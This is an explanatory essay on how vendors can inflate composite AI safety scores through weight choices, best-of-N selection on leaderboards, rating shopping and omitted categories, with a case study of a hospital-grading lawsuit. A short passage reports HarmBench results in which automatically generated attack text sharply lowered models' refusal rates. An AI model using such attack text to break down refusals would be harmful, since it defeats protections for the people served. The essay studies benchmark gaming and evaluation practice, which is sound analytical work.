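Halder and colleagues set the weights according to the buyer's job. They defined five roles: a chief information security officer, a chief AI officer, a security researcher, a head of engineering, and an autonomous AI agent. Each role has weights on 12 to 16 of the 35 measures, based on job descriptions, industry frameworks and practitioners' judgement. The security officer's weights favour finding serious flaws. The head of engineering's weights favour *precision* (the share of a model's warnings that are correct), speed and low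 cost.

The 12 models took 406 tests, half with code that contained a known flaw and half with the corrected version. The table shows four models' scores out of 100 and their ranks among the 12.

| Model | Security officer: score (rank) | Head of engineering: score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.3 (1) | 66.2 (10) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.2 (2) | 73.3 (5) |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4 (11) | 76.7 (2) |
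| Qwen3-Coder | 45.2 (12) | 76.3 (3) |

Halder and colleagues report that scores for the same model differ by up to 31 points between roles, but the largest gap in their figures is 32.7 points, between Qwen3-Coder's score of 77.9 as an AI agent and its score for the security officer. Among the 12 models, the smallest gap between the best and worst role is 17.7 points.

Qwen3-Coder earned its A for heads of engineering by rarely calling any code vulnerable, so it raised few false alarms but missed almost all the real flaws. The weights behind that grade are defensible, since an engineering team that receives many false alarms may stop reading them. But a vendor could truthfully advertise the A, and a buyer who didn't look up the weights might think the model is good at finding flaws. All 12 models got an A as AI agents, so every vendor had at least one top grade to quote.

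Letting buyers choose the role weights is therefore safer than letting vendors choose them. Vendors who may print one score on its own will tend to print the highest, but if a rating body publishes all five scores together, buyers can find the one that fits their job.

### Influence over the benchmark itself

A vendor can also try to influence the weights before anyone runs a test. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe this with a small economic model. Each test item j starts with a weight ω⁰, and vendor i can spend effort ℓ on changing it:

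ωⱼ = ωⱼ⁰ + λ × ℓᵢ × aᵢⱼ

Here a shows whether the item favours the vendor, and λ measures how easily outsiders can influence the benchmark's design. The vendor weighs the reward for a higher score against the effort required. Esposito and Zhang conclude that the incentive to interfere grows with the stakes attached to the score and with λ. Their account suggests that vendors would lobby more over a rating once it is used to award government contracts than over one that only researchers read.

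The conclusion is plausible, but the proof skips a step. In the proof's equations, the weights affect how precisely a score tracks a model's quality, not how high the score is, so the equations don't show how a vendor would gain from changing the weights. For a composite score, the formula for changing a weight supplies the missing step: moving a given amount of weight to or from a category changes the composite in proportion to x − M, the difference between the category's score and the composite. Model A's vendor would gain 5.4 points by taking ten percentage points of weight away from prompt injection, while Model B's would gain 0.8. Vendors whose models score unevenly across categories have the most to gain from lobbying over weights, and the weights also matter most to users of those models.

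Esposito and Zhang point out that a score can be influenced without changing the numerical weights. Excluding an item is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so choosing items is a special case of choosing weights. They think this is the more common form of influence. A committee can decide which kinds of failure to leave out, or when to retire a test on which an influential member does badly, without changing the published formula. They offer no data on how often this happens.

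### The best of several versions

Test results contain sampling noise, so a vendor can raise its score by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Suppose N versions are equally safe and their measured scores differ only by independent, normally distributed errors. The probability that every error is below z standard errors is Φ(z)^N, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and this determines the average value of the largest error. The last column applies that average to Model A's geometric mean, which has a standard error of 0.041.

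| Versions tested | Expected best score above the true value (standard errors) | Expected gain for Model A (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.3 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 8.2 |

If A's true composite is 0.707, the best of ten equally safe versions would score 0.770 on average, above B's 0.752. Five versions would be enough to match B. Under the arithmetic mean, the gain from ten versions would be smaller, 3.7 points, because the standard error is only 0.024. Versions of one model often fail on the same prompts, which also reduces the gain. If their errors had a correlation of 0.75, the gain would be half as large.

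When the versions really differ, part of the gain from picking the best score is real. The real share of the expected gain is τ² / (τ² + σ²), where σ is the standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the versions' true scores. If the two are equal, half the gain would remain on a new test. Picking the best version helps the vendor's users, but the score used to pick it is too high.

#### The Leaderboard Illusion

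Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, looked for this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard where people ask a question, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into ratings by estimating each AI model's strength from its wins and losses, allowing for the strength of its opponents. The ratings measure voters' preferences rather than safety.

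The Arena let providers test private versions of their models without publishing the scores. The researchers combined records of two million comparisons from several sources, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they collected about 5,800 comparisons from the Arena between January and March 2025. They identified 27 private versions from Meta, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. Including the leaderboard for models that process images brings Meta's total to 43.

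Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they say the study grew out of their experience submitting them. This gives them an interest in the outcome, though they disclose it clearly.

They also ran two experiments on the live site. In one, they submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. In the other, they submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B that had both done well in internal tests. The versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

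The identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points, so each score had a standard error of about 11 if the margins are 95 per cent intervals. The 17-point gap between them is about 1.1 times the standard error of the difference, which is ordinary noise. The 38-point gap between the larger versions is about 2.2 times its standard error, so voters probably preferred one of them.

The study's simulations are less useful. Singh and colleagues say in one place that privately testing ten versions gains about 100 points, and in another that testing twenty gains about 50. Under the formula for the best of N, scores would need a standard deviation of 65 points to produce the first gain and 27 points to produce the second. With the standard error of 11 points from their own experiment, noise alone would add about 17 points for ten versions and 22 points for the 27 versions Meta tested. That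 is far less than 100 points, but enough to pass several models in a crowded part of the ranking.

Testing more versions also lets a provider that serves its own models collect more of the questions people ask, which it could use to train for the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues collected 19.4 per cent of the prompts with three versions, compared with 5.9 per cent with one.

#### The Arena's reply

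LMArena, which operates the Arena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024, and that any provider may submit as many versions as capacity allows. It also says it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, counting those that process images. It objects, fairly, that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary. It estimates that the bias is about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, and that it fades as new votes arrive.

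The figure of 11 points is consistent with the experiment, in which the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B had wider margins of error. The best of 50 equally good versions should score 2.25 standard errors too high, so 11 points implies a standard error of about 5. Scores become more precise as votes accumulate, so the bias is largest soon after a model appears, when a vendor is also most likely to announce its rank.

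LMArena responded to the experiment with identical copies by saying that the difference in scores was within the expected noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a vendor that keeps the best of many scores benefits from this noise. The programmer Simon Willison made a related complaint about LMArena's first reply on Twitter, which said that it publishes only the score of the model a vendor releases. He objected that this ignored cherry-picking, since a vendor could still use the scores to choose which model to release and keep the other scores private.

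The operators promised that if a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, they would mark the released model's score as provisional until it received 2,000 new votes. This helps, but a provider could test exactly ten and avoid the label. The score could also stay biased if it includes votes from testing. If a model had 3,000 of those and 2,000 new votes, all counted equally, about 60 per cent of the original bias would remain. Calculating the score from the new votes alone would remove it.

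Singh and colleagues proposed stricter rules under which the Arena would permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each provider to a fixed number of versions at a time, such as three. Picking the best score from three equally good versions would still give an expected advantage of 0.85 standard errors, less than half the advantage from 27 versions. Publishing every score would help more, because readers could see how many versions were tested and how far apart their scores were.

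### Choosing among rating bodies

A vendor can also look for a more generous rating body without changing the model or its results. Economists have studied this in credit markets, where issuers of bonds and similar assets pay agencies to rate them. *Ratings shopping and asset complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models an issuer that sees several ratings and discloses only the most favourable before selling the asset. The ratings investors see are then too high on average, even if every agency is unbiased.

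How much an issuer gains depends on how much the rating agencies disagree. Agencies give similar ratings to simple assets, so issuers have little reason to shop around, but ratings of complex assets differ enough to make it worthwhile. In a summary for general readers, Skreta and Veldkamp explain that issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s but the problem seemed to have appeared only recently, so they looked for what had triggered it. They concluded that it was the growing complexity of assets.

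AI safety resembles the complex case. Rating bodies disagree about which categories to include, how to judge responses and how to combine the results, so their scores can differ a lot even without sampling noise. Model A leads under the arithmetic mean and Model B under the geometric mean, so each vendor could find an honest rating body that ranks its model first. Enkrypt AI's leaderboard offers two formulas for the same five tests on one page, and a vendor would naturally quote whichever makes its model look better.

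The comparison with credit ratings has limits, because anyone with access to a released model can test it and publish the result without the vendor's consent. The vendor can't suppress a bad rating, although it can still choose which ratings to advertise. Shopping for a good rating is easiest before release, when outsiders depend on the vendor for access.

### A search for gaming across benchmarks

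The Arena study shows that vendors had the opportunity to select, and how much they can gain by it. It doesn't show that benchmark results in general are inflated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tested directly for such inflation and found no statistically significant evidence of it. Three of the paper's five authors work at Epoch AI, a research institute, and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the work and whose models are in the data.

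Their method places models and benchmarks on one scale. It predicts a model's score from the difference between its capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply the score on a given benchmark rises with capability. The predicted score is 50 per cent when a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues estimated these quantities from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

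The researchers called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading AI companies had publicly reported a result on it. If companies train for the benchmarks they report, or choose to report the ones on which their models score well, models should look more capable on those benchmarks than on the rest. The researchers compared 9 benchmarks that companies had reported with 10 that they had not, using only benchmarks from 2024 onwards to keep the two groups similar in difficulty.

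Models did look 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks. Ho and colleagues describe this as a sixth of a year's progress, but at their estimate of 0.55 units a year it is slightly more than a fifth. To see whether chance could explain the difference, they repeatedly divided the benchmarks into two random groups and measured the gap between them. Random groups often produced a gap at least as large, with p-values (the proportion of such cases) ranging from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaging 0.22.

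With only 19 benchmarks, the test could have detected a large advantage that many companies shared, but not a modest one. If the gaps between random groups follow a normal distribution, an average p-value of 0.22 implies that the difference needed to be at least roughly 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to six months of progress, to be significant. The estimated difference of 0.12 is in the direction that gaming would produce, but the data are consistent with either no gaming or a moderate amount.

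The definition of the two groups also hides selection by individual companies. If one company reports a benchmark and another omits it because of a bad result, the benchmark falls in the "optimized-for" group for both. A single company that selected its results aggressively would have little effect on an average over all the models.

Some of the data choices make an effect harder to detect. Ho and colleagues left out systems that were heavily optimised for one benchmark, which is sensible for measuring general progress but removes the clearest cases of gaming. When a model had several results under different settings, they used the highest, which is a small version of picking the best of N and can occur in both groups.

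The test also covered capabilities such as coding and mathematics, not safety. Companies compete to show they lead in those skills, which outsiders test often. A vendor that left a bad result on privacy or prompt injection out of its safety report would not have appeared in these data.

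## Categories a vendor does not report

Model A's vendor gains by leaving out prompt injection only if someone fills the gap with a number above 0.40. A reader might do this by assuming the missing result is about average. A rating body might do it through its formula, which needs either a number for the missing category or a rule for calculating the score without one.

### Why silence should not pay

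Two 1981 economics papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, argued that a seller should gain nothing by hiding a bad result. In both, the seller knows how good the product is and may withhold that information, but cannot lie about it because buyers can check any claim.

Suppose readers know that one of the two models has a safe rate of 0.40 on prompt injection and the other 0.70, but not which is which. With the geometric mean, the argument goes as follows:

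1. If a vendor doesn't report the category, readers start by assuming the average, 0.55.
2. A's vendor stays silent, because 0.55 would raise its composite from 0.707 to 0.786. B's vendor reports, because silence would lower its composite from 0.752 to 0.694.
3. Readers realise that only the vendor with the lower result has a reason to stay silent. They revise the missing score down to 0.40, and A's composite returns to 0.707.

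With more vendors, the same reasoning takes several rounds. Suppose five models, including A and B, have safe rates of 0.80, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.30 on prompt injection.

| Round | What readers assume about a missing score | Models whose vendors then report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.80 and 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.30 | None |

In each round, readers assume that every unreported result equals the average of the unreported results. Unless those results are all the same, the best one is above the average, so its vendor gains by reporting it. This continues until only the worst result is unreported, and by then readers know what it is. Economists call this *unravelling*.

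### Where the argument fails

Readers must know that the vendor has a result to hide. Ronald Dye dropped this assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), which allows for the possibility that a silent party has no information. Suppose each of the five vendors has a 20 per cent chance of never having run the injection test. Readers can't tell such a vendor from one that ran the test and disliked the result. The vendors at 0.40 and 0.30 then stay silent if they have results, and readers estimate a missing score as

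(0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.35) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.43

Untested models average 0.55, and the two hidden results, out of five tested, average 0.35. Model A's composite rises from 0.707 to 0.722. If half the vendors had never run the test, readers would assume 0.49, and Model A would get 0.758 and overtake Model B. The more often vendors skip a test, the more easily one of them can hide a bad result. A vendor that expects to do badly can also skip the test and truthfully say that it has nothing to report.

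Testing also costs money and time, so a vendor may leave a category unreported even when it has no bad result to hide. Suppose running and documenting the injection test costs a vendor as much as a six-point rise in readers' estimate of its score on that test is worth to it. In the third round, reporting would raise readers' estimate for A by only five points, from 0.35 to 0.40, so A's vendor stays silent. Readers then put A's composite at 0.676, below its true value.

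The argument also depends on readers noticing the missing category. A reader who sees only an advertised composite of 0.939, calculated without prompt injection, has no reason to be suspicious. If a fifth of readers accepted that figure and the rest assumed the true 0.40, the average impression of Model A would be slightly better than that of Model B. Even a small number of inattentive readers gives A's vendor some reason to leave the category out.

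### Four rules for a missing score

When a vendor does not report a category, a rating body can rescale the other weights, fill in an average, fill in a low score, or refuse to give a grade. The table shows the result of each rule for Models A and B in the group of five, using the geometric mean. With every category reported, A scores 0.707 and B scores 0.752.

| Rule | Model A without injection | Model B without injection | When leaving the category out raises the score |
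|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale the other weights | 0.939 | 0.780 | The result is below the model's own composite |
| Fill in the average, 0.55 | 0.786 | 0.694 | The result is below the average used |
| Fill in the lowest result, 0.30 | 0.642 | 0.567 | The result is below the number used |
| Withhold the grade | None | None | No score to raise, but it helps if readers think better of an ungraded model |

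AgentCanary and SecLens use rescaling, which favors a model with one bad category more than the other rules do. Rescaling is fair when the unreported category doesn't apply to the product, as long as someone other than the vendor decides whether it applies.

A rating body that replaces missing scores with the average can only average the results it has. If the vendors at 0.40 and 0.30 stay silent, the reported results average 0.68. The vendor at 0.55 then gains by withdrawing its result, which raises the average to 0.75. The vendor at 0.70 then gains by withdrawing too, which leaves the best result, 0.80, as the estimate for every other vendor. Model A's composite would then be 0.890. This is the reverse of the unravelling in the 1981 argument, because the formula estimates a missing score from the vendors that report, while readers in that argument estimate it from the vendors that stay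 silent. A rating body can stop the process by fixing the substitute score in advance, for example from tests it ran itself.

Filling in a low score removes most of the gain from hiding a result, but only if the score is low enough. If the rating body uses the lowest *reported* result and the vendor at 0.30 withholds its result, that vendor gets 0.40 and still benefits. The main objection is that the filled-in score may be false. If the vendor of a model like B had simply not run the test, it would get 0.567 instead of 0.752, and a buyer would wrongly conclude that the model is easy to hijack.

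Withholding the grade avoids inventing a result. It also deprives A's vendor of a composite that includes its good results on harmful requests and privacy, so the vendor loses more by hiding a category. But the vendor can now choose whether to receive a grade at all, just as it could choose whether to report one category. It will prefer no grade if buyers assume that an ungraded model is better than 0.707, which depends on the same things as before, such as how many models go ungraded for reasons other than hiding a bad result.

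A rating body could instead publish a range. If the missing result could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.80, Model A's composite lies between 0.642 and 0.890. This range accurately reflects what the other two results support, but at 25 points it is too wide to rank the model against B.

### The Leapfrog hospital grades

A court case over American hospital grades concerns the use of low scores for missing data. The Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit founded in 2000 by employers and other large buyers of healthcare, grades hospitals from A to F twice a year. It uses 22 measures drawn from federal data and a voluntary survey, according to WLRN's *43 Florida hospitals earn Leapfrog's straight-A recognition for patient safety* (2026).

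Until 2024, if a hospital declined the survey, Leapfrog could fill in the missing data with averages or other public information, WUSF (2026) reported. That year it began giving such hospitals its lowest rating, "Limited Achievement", on measures including computerised ordering of medicines, bar-code checks when staff give medicines to patients, and intensive care unit staffing. The rule covered four measures and applied when a hospital had no data from the two preceding years, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog ordered to remove safety grades for 5 Tenet hospitals*.

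Five South Florida hospitals owned by Tenet Healthcare stopped taking part in the survey in 2021. Healthcare Dive reports that they scored 370 out of 400 on the four measures that year, and 60 out of 400 under the new rule. In spring 2025, three of them received an F and two received a D. They had sued Leapfrog that April to stop it from using the method, but did not seek damages.

#### The ruling and Leapfrog's reply

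On 6 March 2026, after a trial without a jury, federal judge Donald Middlebrooks ruled for the hospitals. He held that Leapfrog had violated the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Leapfrog Barred from Grading Five Florida Hospitals* (2026). In his view, the method had "no scientific basis" and misrepresented how safe the hospitals were. The Miami Herald quotes him as saying that the grades resulted from an "acknowledged goal of punishing nonparticipants". He also found evidence that Leapfrog meant to push hospitals into the survey for its own financial benefit. Taking part in the survey is free, but Leapfrog charges hospitals and others to license its data.

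Middlebrooks ordered Leapfrog to remove the five hospitals' grades for the three rounds from fall 2024 through fall 2025, and to stop grading those hospitals by this method or a similar one. Leapfrog also had to tell its paying licensees that a court had found the method deceptive and unfair.

Leah Binder, Leapfrog's chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare she was "vehemently opposed" to the decision. She said that Leapfrog's witnesses had described filling in missing scores as common practice among rating organisations, and that doing so had not harmed the five hospitals' scores. The judge had noted that Leapfrog's advisory panel never voted on the change. Binder replied that such panels advise by consensus and that every member had supported the change. She also objected to treating hospitals as "consumers" under the Florida law, arguing that a company could then sue a credit rating agency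 for downgrading it.

Leapfrog complied by changing its rule for all hospitals. In its spring 2026 report, it stopped grading any hospital that declined the survey (Southwick, 2026, *Leapfrog Group's legal battle over hospital report cards*). This left about 450 hospitals without a grade. In March, Binder promised that a new method would let Leapfrog grade all hospitals by the fall. But the fall report graded 2,366 hospitals and listed another 447 as "Grade Not Assigned" (Castro, 2026, *Map Shows the Worst States to End up in Hospital*). Only 38 of the graded hospitals received a D or an F. A hospital that expects one of those grades can now avoid it by declining the survey.

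#### The June decision and the appeal

In June 2026, Middlebrooks denied Leapfrog's request to reconsider his ruling. WUSF's headline, *Federal judge denies Leapfrog Group's appeal of decision on hospital safety grades*, is misleading because the appeal was before the Eleventh Circuit, not him. Leapfrog had filed the appeal in May, while its request to Middlebrooks was still pending. Leapfrog Group's *Notice of Appeal* (2026) describes the filing as protective and acknowledges that it was premature. The Eleventh Circuit's *Order* (2026) states that the notice would take effect once Middlebrooks had decided the pending request.

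Twenter (2026) dates the denial to 17 June and lists the three arguments that Leapfrog had made under the First Amendment, which protects free speech:

- Its grades are protected opinion.
- The court could not issue an injunction without finding actual malice, which means that Leapfrog knew the grades were false or recklessly disregarded the truth.
- The order is a prior restraint, an unconstitutional ban on future speech.

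The judge also put on hold the hospitals' request that Leapfrog pay $10.5 million in legal fees. The hospitals can refile it once Leapfrog has exhausted its appeals.

Leapfrog filed its brief with the Eleventh Circuit on 10 September. According to WUSF's *Leapfrog appeals judge's ruling for South Florida hospitals over safety grades* (2026), Leapfrog argues that its grades are judgements about safety, not objective scientific fact, and that even if a court treats the grades as fact, the hospitals failed to prove malice. Law360's *Media Backs Hospital Ratings Co. in 1st Amendment Dispute* reported that news companies have backed Leapfrog. The appeal was still pending on 20 November 2026.

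A few days later, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, brought a separate suit against Leapfrog and Binder. He alleges that Leapfrog misled consumers by giving the lowest possible scores without supporting data (Gay, 2026, *Florida sues hospital rating group over allegedly misleading safety grades*). He also accuses it of passing off unvetted penalties as grades backed by experts (LaPointe, 2026, *Florida AG sues Leapfrog over 'bogus' hospital grades*). Both claims are unproven.

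#### What the ruling leaves open

The court ruled on whether Leapfrog deceived consumers and treated the hospitals unfairly under one state's law. It did not settle whether the low scores on the four measures made a meaningful difference to the grades. Middlebrooks wrote that the trial had not produced a "dispositive answer" to that question, although he thought several considerations supported the hospitals.

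The Leapfrog Group says that in spring 2025 more than 400 hospitals declined the survey and still got better grades than the five. This shows that a hospital could decline without getting an F, but many of those hospitals might have done better still if their missing scores had been filled in differently. Recalculating each hospital's grade with and without the filled-in scores would test this directly. Leapfrog says it publishes all its data and calculations, so outsiders should be able to do this.

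Whether the lowest rating is a good *estimate* of a missing result is a separate statistical question. Leapfrog argued in court that hospitals decline the survey to hide poor performance, which is the unravelling argument. The judge said this reflected a "certain hubris", and witnesses gave other reasons, such as the time the survey takes. The hospitals' executives said they first stopped taking part during the strain of the COVID-19 pandemic. The hospitals' 370 points in 2021 are some evidence that the lowest rating was too harsh, but that evidence is old, and a hospital can get worse in four years. Hospitals that declined the survey and later returned to it would provide better evidence. If their first results after returning were mostly poor, a low estimate would be reasonable for hospitals that decline as a group, though still wrong for some of them.

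The four low scores served both as an estimate of safety and as a penalty for not reporting, and readers who saw an F could not tell the two apart. An AI rating body that wants to penalise vendors for not reporting could avoid this confusion by calculating the composite from the reported results, showing the deduction separately and labelling the category "not reported". The Florida court did not rule on whether a labelled penalty would be lawful, and the Eleventh Circuit may yet overturn its decision.

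### Gaps in AI developers' safety reporting

The unravelling argument would work better for AI models if developers routinely ran the same safety tests, because a missing result would then stand out, but in 2024 they did not. *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, tabulates whether the developers of 24 prominent models or the creators of five safety benchmarks had published a result for the current model, only for an earlier version, or not at all. It concludes that prominent models lacked coverage. It also cites a survey that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and others had used only 12 to evaluate leading models as of March 2024.

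Kaiyom and colleagues filled the gaps by running all five benchmarks on all 24 models themselves, so vendors could not choose which results appeared. Their results also showed how much a vendor can conceal without leaving out a whole category. They ran HarmBench in its plain form and with added text generated automatically to break down refusals. Across the nine models compared, scores were on average 25.9 per cent lower with the added text.

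| Model | Plain HarmBench | HarmBench with attack text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.913 | 0.625 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.849 | 0.765 |

Claude 3 Haiku was ahead on the plain prompts but well behind under attack. If its vendor had published only the plain result, a table of reported categories would not have shown this weakness.

#### A standard for what to report

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting such details. It applies to benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. The team consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The resulting checklist asks, among other things, for

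- the number of test items, an example and the method of scoring
- the exact model version and the safeguards active during the test
- measures of uncertainty and the number of runs
- results under alternative testing conditions
- a comparison with human performance, or a reason for not having one
- the results that would rule a dangerous capability in or out.

Several of these items address kinds of selective reporting that McCaslin and colleagues describe. A company can publish results only for a model with its safeguards switched on, which makes the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. A company can also modify a published benchmark, as OpenAI did for its o3 model when it turned a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into one with open-ended questions. The researchers accept that such changes can improve a test, but readers need to know about them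 to interpret the score.

STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests. It therefore helps with one premise of the unravelling argument, that readers can check what a vendor claims. It does less about omissions, because the summary checklist has no question about whether the company ran other tests and left them out, so a company could describe one favourable benchmark perfectly and omit an unfavourable one.

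The standard does address one good reason for withholding details of these tests, which is that some could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave such details out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether a vendor is protecting the public or its own reputation. In Dye's terms, the statement removes an innocent explanation that vendors with bad results could otherwise give for withholding details.

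#### What the 2026 counts show

The largest recent count comes from *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool that collects published results and information about the tests behind them, then flags what is missing. The tool covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. The benchmarks measure all kinds of abilities, so the figures describe AI evaluation in general, not just safety testing.

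The collection has results for at most 2.8 per cent of the roughly 3.7 million possible pairs of model and benchmark. Most of the other results must be missing for harmless reasons, since nobody would run hundreds of old or irrelevant tests on a new model. But with so many gaps, a vendor can easily leave out a bad result without readers noticing. Readers become suspicious only when they have a short list of tests that every vendor should report, which is one argument for the compulsory test sets discussed in a later section.

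Reuel and colleagues also found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2 per cent of the pairs that had any, so readers have no second measurement for comparison. When several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the tool's 5 per cent threshold in 51.9 per cent of cases. Different settings can cause such differences, so they don't prove misreporting. But readers often can't check the settings, because 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lack at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the sampling temperature (which controls how random the answers are). When a developer and an outside party had both reported, the outside reports included 16.6 per cent of these details and the developers' reports included none.

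Researchers cannot tell from the collection how many blanks conceal bad results. To find out, they would need to know which tests each developer ran and compare the published results with the unpublished ones. A public register of planned tests would make this possible if developers registered each test before seeing the result.

Researchers who compare models also have to estimate the results that vendors don't report. For *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) collected public evidence on ten models for seven indicators, including resistance to attacks, privacy and transparency. They estimated 13 of the 70 values (19 per cent), enough for each model to have at least one estimate. If the seven indicators were averaged with equal weights, an error of 20 points in one estimate would move a model's score by about 3 points, which is more than the gap between adjacent models in many rankings.

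Ulurmak and Kurban present their comparison as an illustration, not a ranking, and argue for reporting capability, safe behaviour and disclosure separately instead of merging them into one safety score. Their caution is reasonable because their indicators come from sources with different test methods, and rescaling the numbers doesn't make those methods equivalent. A rating body that still wants a single score should mark each estimated value, so that readers can try higher or lower values and see whether the ranking changes.

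## Where a composite score directs developers' effort

If vendors must report every category under fixed weights, they can still raise their composite score by improving the model. Training takes money, computing time and skilled staff, so a developer has to choose which category to work on first. The composite influences that choice because it determines how many points each improvement earns.

### Effort on tasks that nobody tests

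No benchmark tests everything that matters. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a similar problem, in which an agent has several tasks and is paid according to imperfect measures of the results. Rewarding the measured tasks more strongly can draw effort away from the others. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) adapts this model to AI benchmarks, with a developer as the agent.

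A small example shows the effect. Suppose a developer can work on refusing harmful requests, which the benchmark tests, and on resisting attacks spread over long conversations, which it doesn't. A unit of effort on either task is worth 1 to society. Customers notice part of the benefit, so the developer already earns 0.5 per unit on each. Its costs are

cost = ½a₁² + ½a₂² + ½a₁a₂

where a₁ is the effort on the tested task and a₂ the effort on the untested one. Because of the last term, work on one task costs more when the developer is busy with the other, as happens when the same engineers do both. If a good benchmark result brings an extra reward of v per unit, the developer raises each effort until its marginal cost equals its reward:

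a₁ + ½a₂ = 0.5 + v

a₂ + ½a₁ = 0.5

| Extra reward for the tested task | Effort on tested task | Effort on untested task | Value to society minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

If the tested task were the only one, a reward of 0.5 would be ideal because the developer would earn exactly what its effort is worth. With a second, untested task, that reward leads the developer to stop all work on the untested task, and society is no better off than without the benchmark. The best reward in this case is 0.25. Testing both tasks would help more. With an extra reward of 0.5 for each, the developer would put 0.67 into each task, and the net value would rise to 0.67.

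The result holds only if the two tasks compete for resources. If they shared no staff or computing time, the last term of the cost would disappear and the reward would not affect the untested task. If the same training improved both, rewarding the tested task would also help the untested one.

### How each mean divides a budget

Suppose the benchmark tests two categories and gives them equal weight. Raising the safe rate from 0 to 1 costs $1 million on harmful requests and $4 million on prompt injection. Every point within a category costs the same, and the developer has $1.6 million to spend. The table shows how the developer would spend it to get the highest composite under each mean.

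| Mean | Spending on harmful requests ($ million) | Spending on prompt injection ($ million) | Safe rates | Average safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 and 0.15 | 0.575 |
| Geometric | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Harmonic | 0.53 | 1.07 | 0.53 and 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Minimum | 0.32 | 1.28 | 0.32 and 0.32 | 0.32 |

Under the arithmetic mean, a point in either category raises the composite score by the same amount, so the developer improves the cheaper category first. It works on harmful requests until that rate reaches 1.00, and only then starts on prompt injection. Under the minimum, the composite score rises only if both rates rise, and raising both by one point costs $50,000.

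For the geometric mean, let x be the safe rate in a category, c the cost of a full score, w the weight and B the budget. The developer maximises w₁ ln x₁ + w₂ ln x₂ while keeping c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ equal to B. At the best split, the last dollar must add as much in one category as in the other:

w₁ / (c₁x₁) = w₂ / (c₂x₂)

The spending on a category is cx, so spending is proportional to the weights. Because the weights sum to 1,

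cᵢxᵢ = wᵢB, and therefore xᵢ = wᵢB / cᵢ

as long as no safe rate reaches 1. Costs don't affect how the developer divides its money, but they determine what the money buys. Prompt injection is four times as expensive, so the same $0.8 million produces a quarter of the safe rate. The geometric mean balances spending, and an expensive category can remain unsafe. If a full score on prompt injection cost $40 million, the developer would reach 0.80 and 0.02. Under the arithmetic mean it would reach 1.00 and 0.015, so the geometric mean would give up 20 points on harmful requests to gain half a point on prompt injection.

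A rating body that wanted equal safe rates could make the geometric weights proportional to the costs. In the original example, weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give 0.32 in both categories. Changing the weights of an arithmetic mean doesn't work as well, because the developer always starts with the category that offers the most weight per dollar. It chooses 0.15 on prompt injection and 1.00 in the other category until the weight on prompt injection passes 0.8, then switches to 0.40 and 0. Either method requires the rating body to know the costs, which differ between developers.

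The safest outcome depends on who causes the failures. If ordinary users send the same number of prompts in both categories and every failure does the same harm, the arithmetic mean is best because it leads to the highest average safe rate. If an attacker can choose the category and does equal damage in either, the minimum is best because the lowest safe rate matters most.

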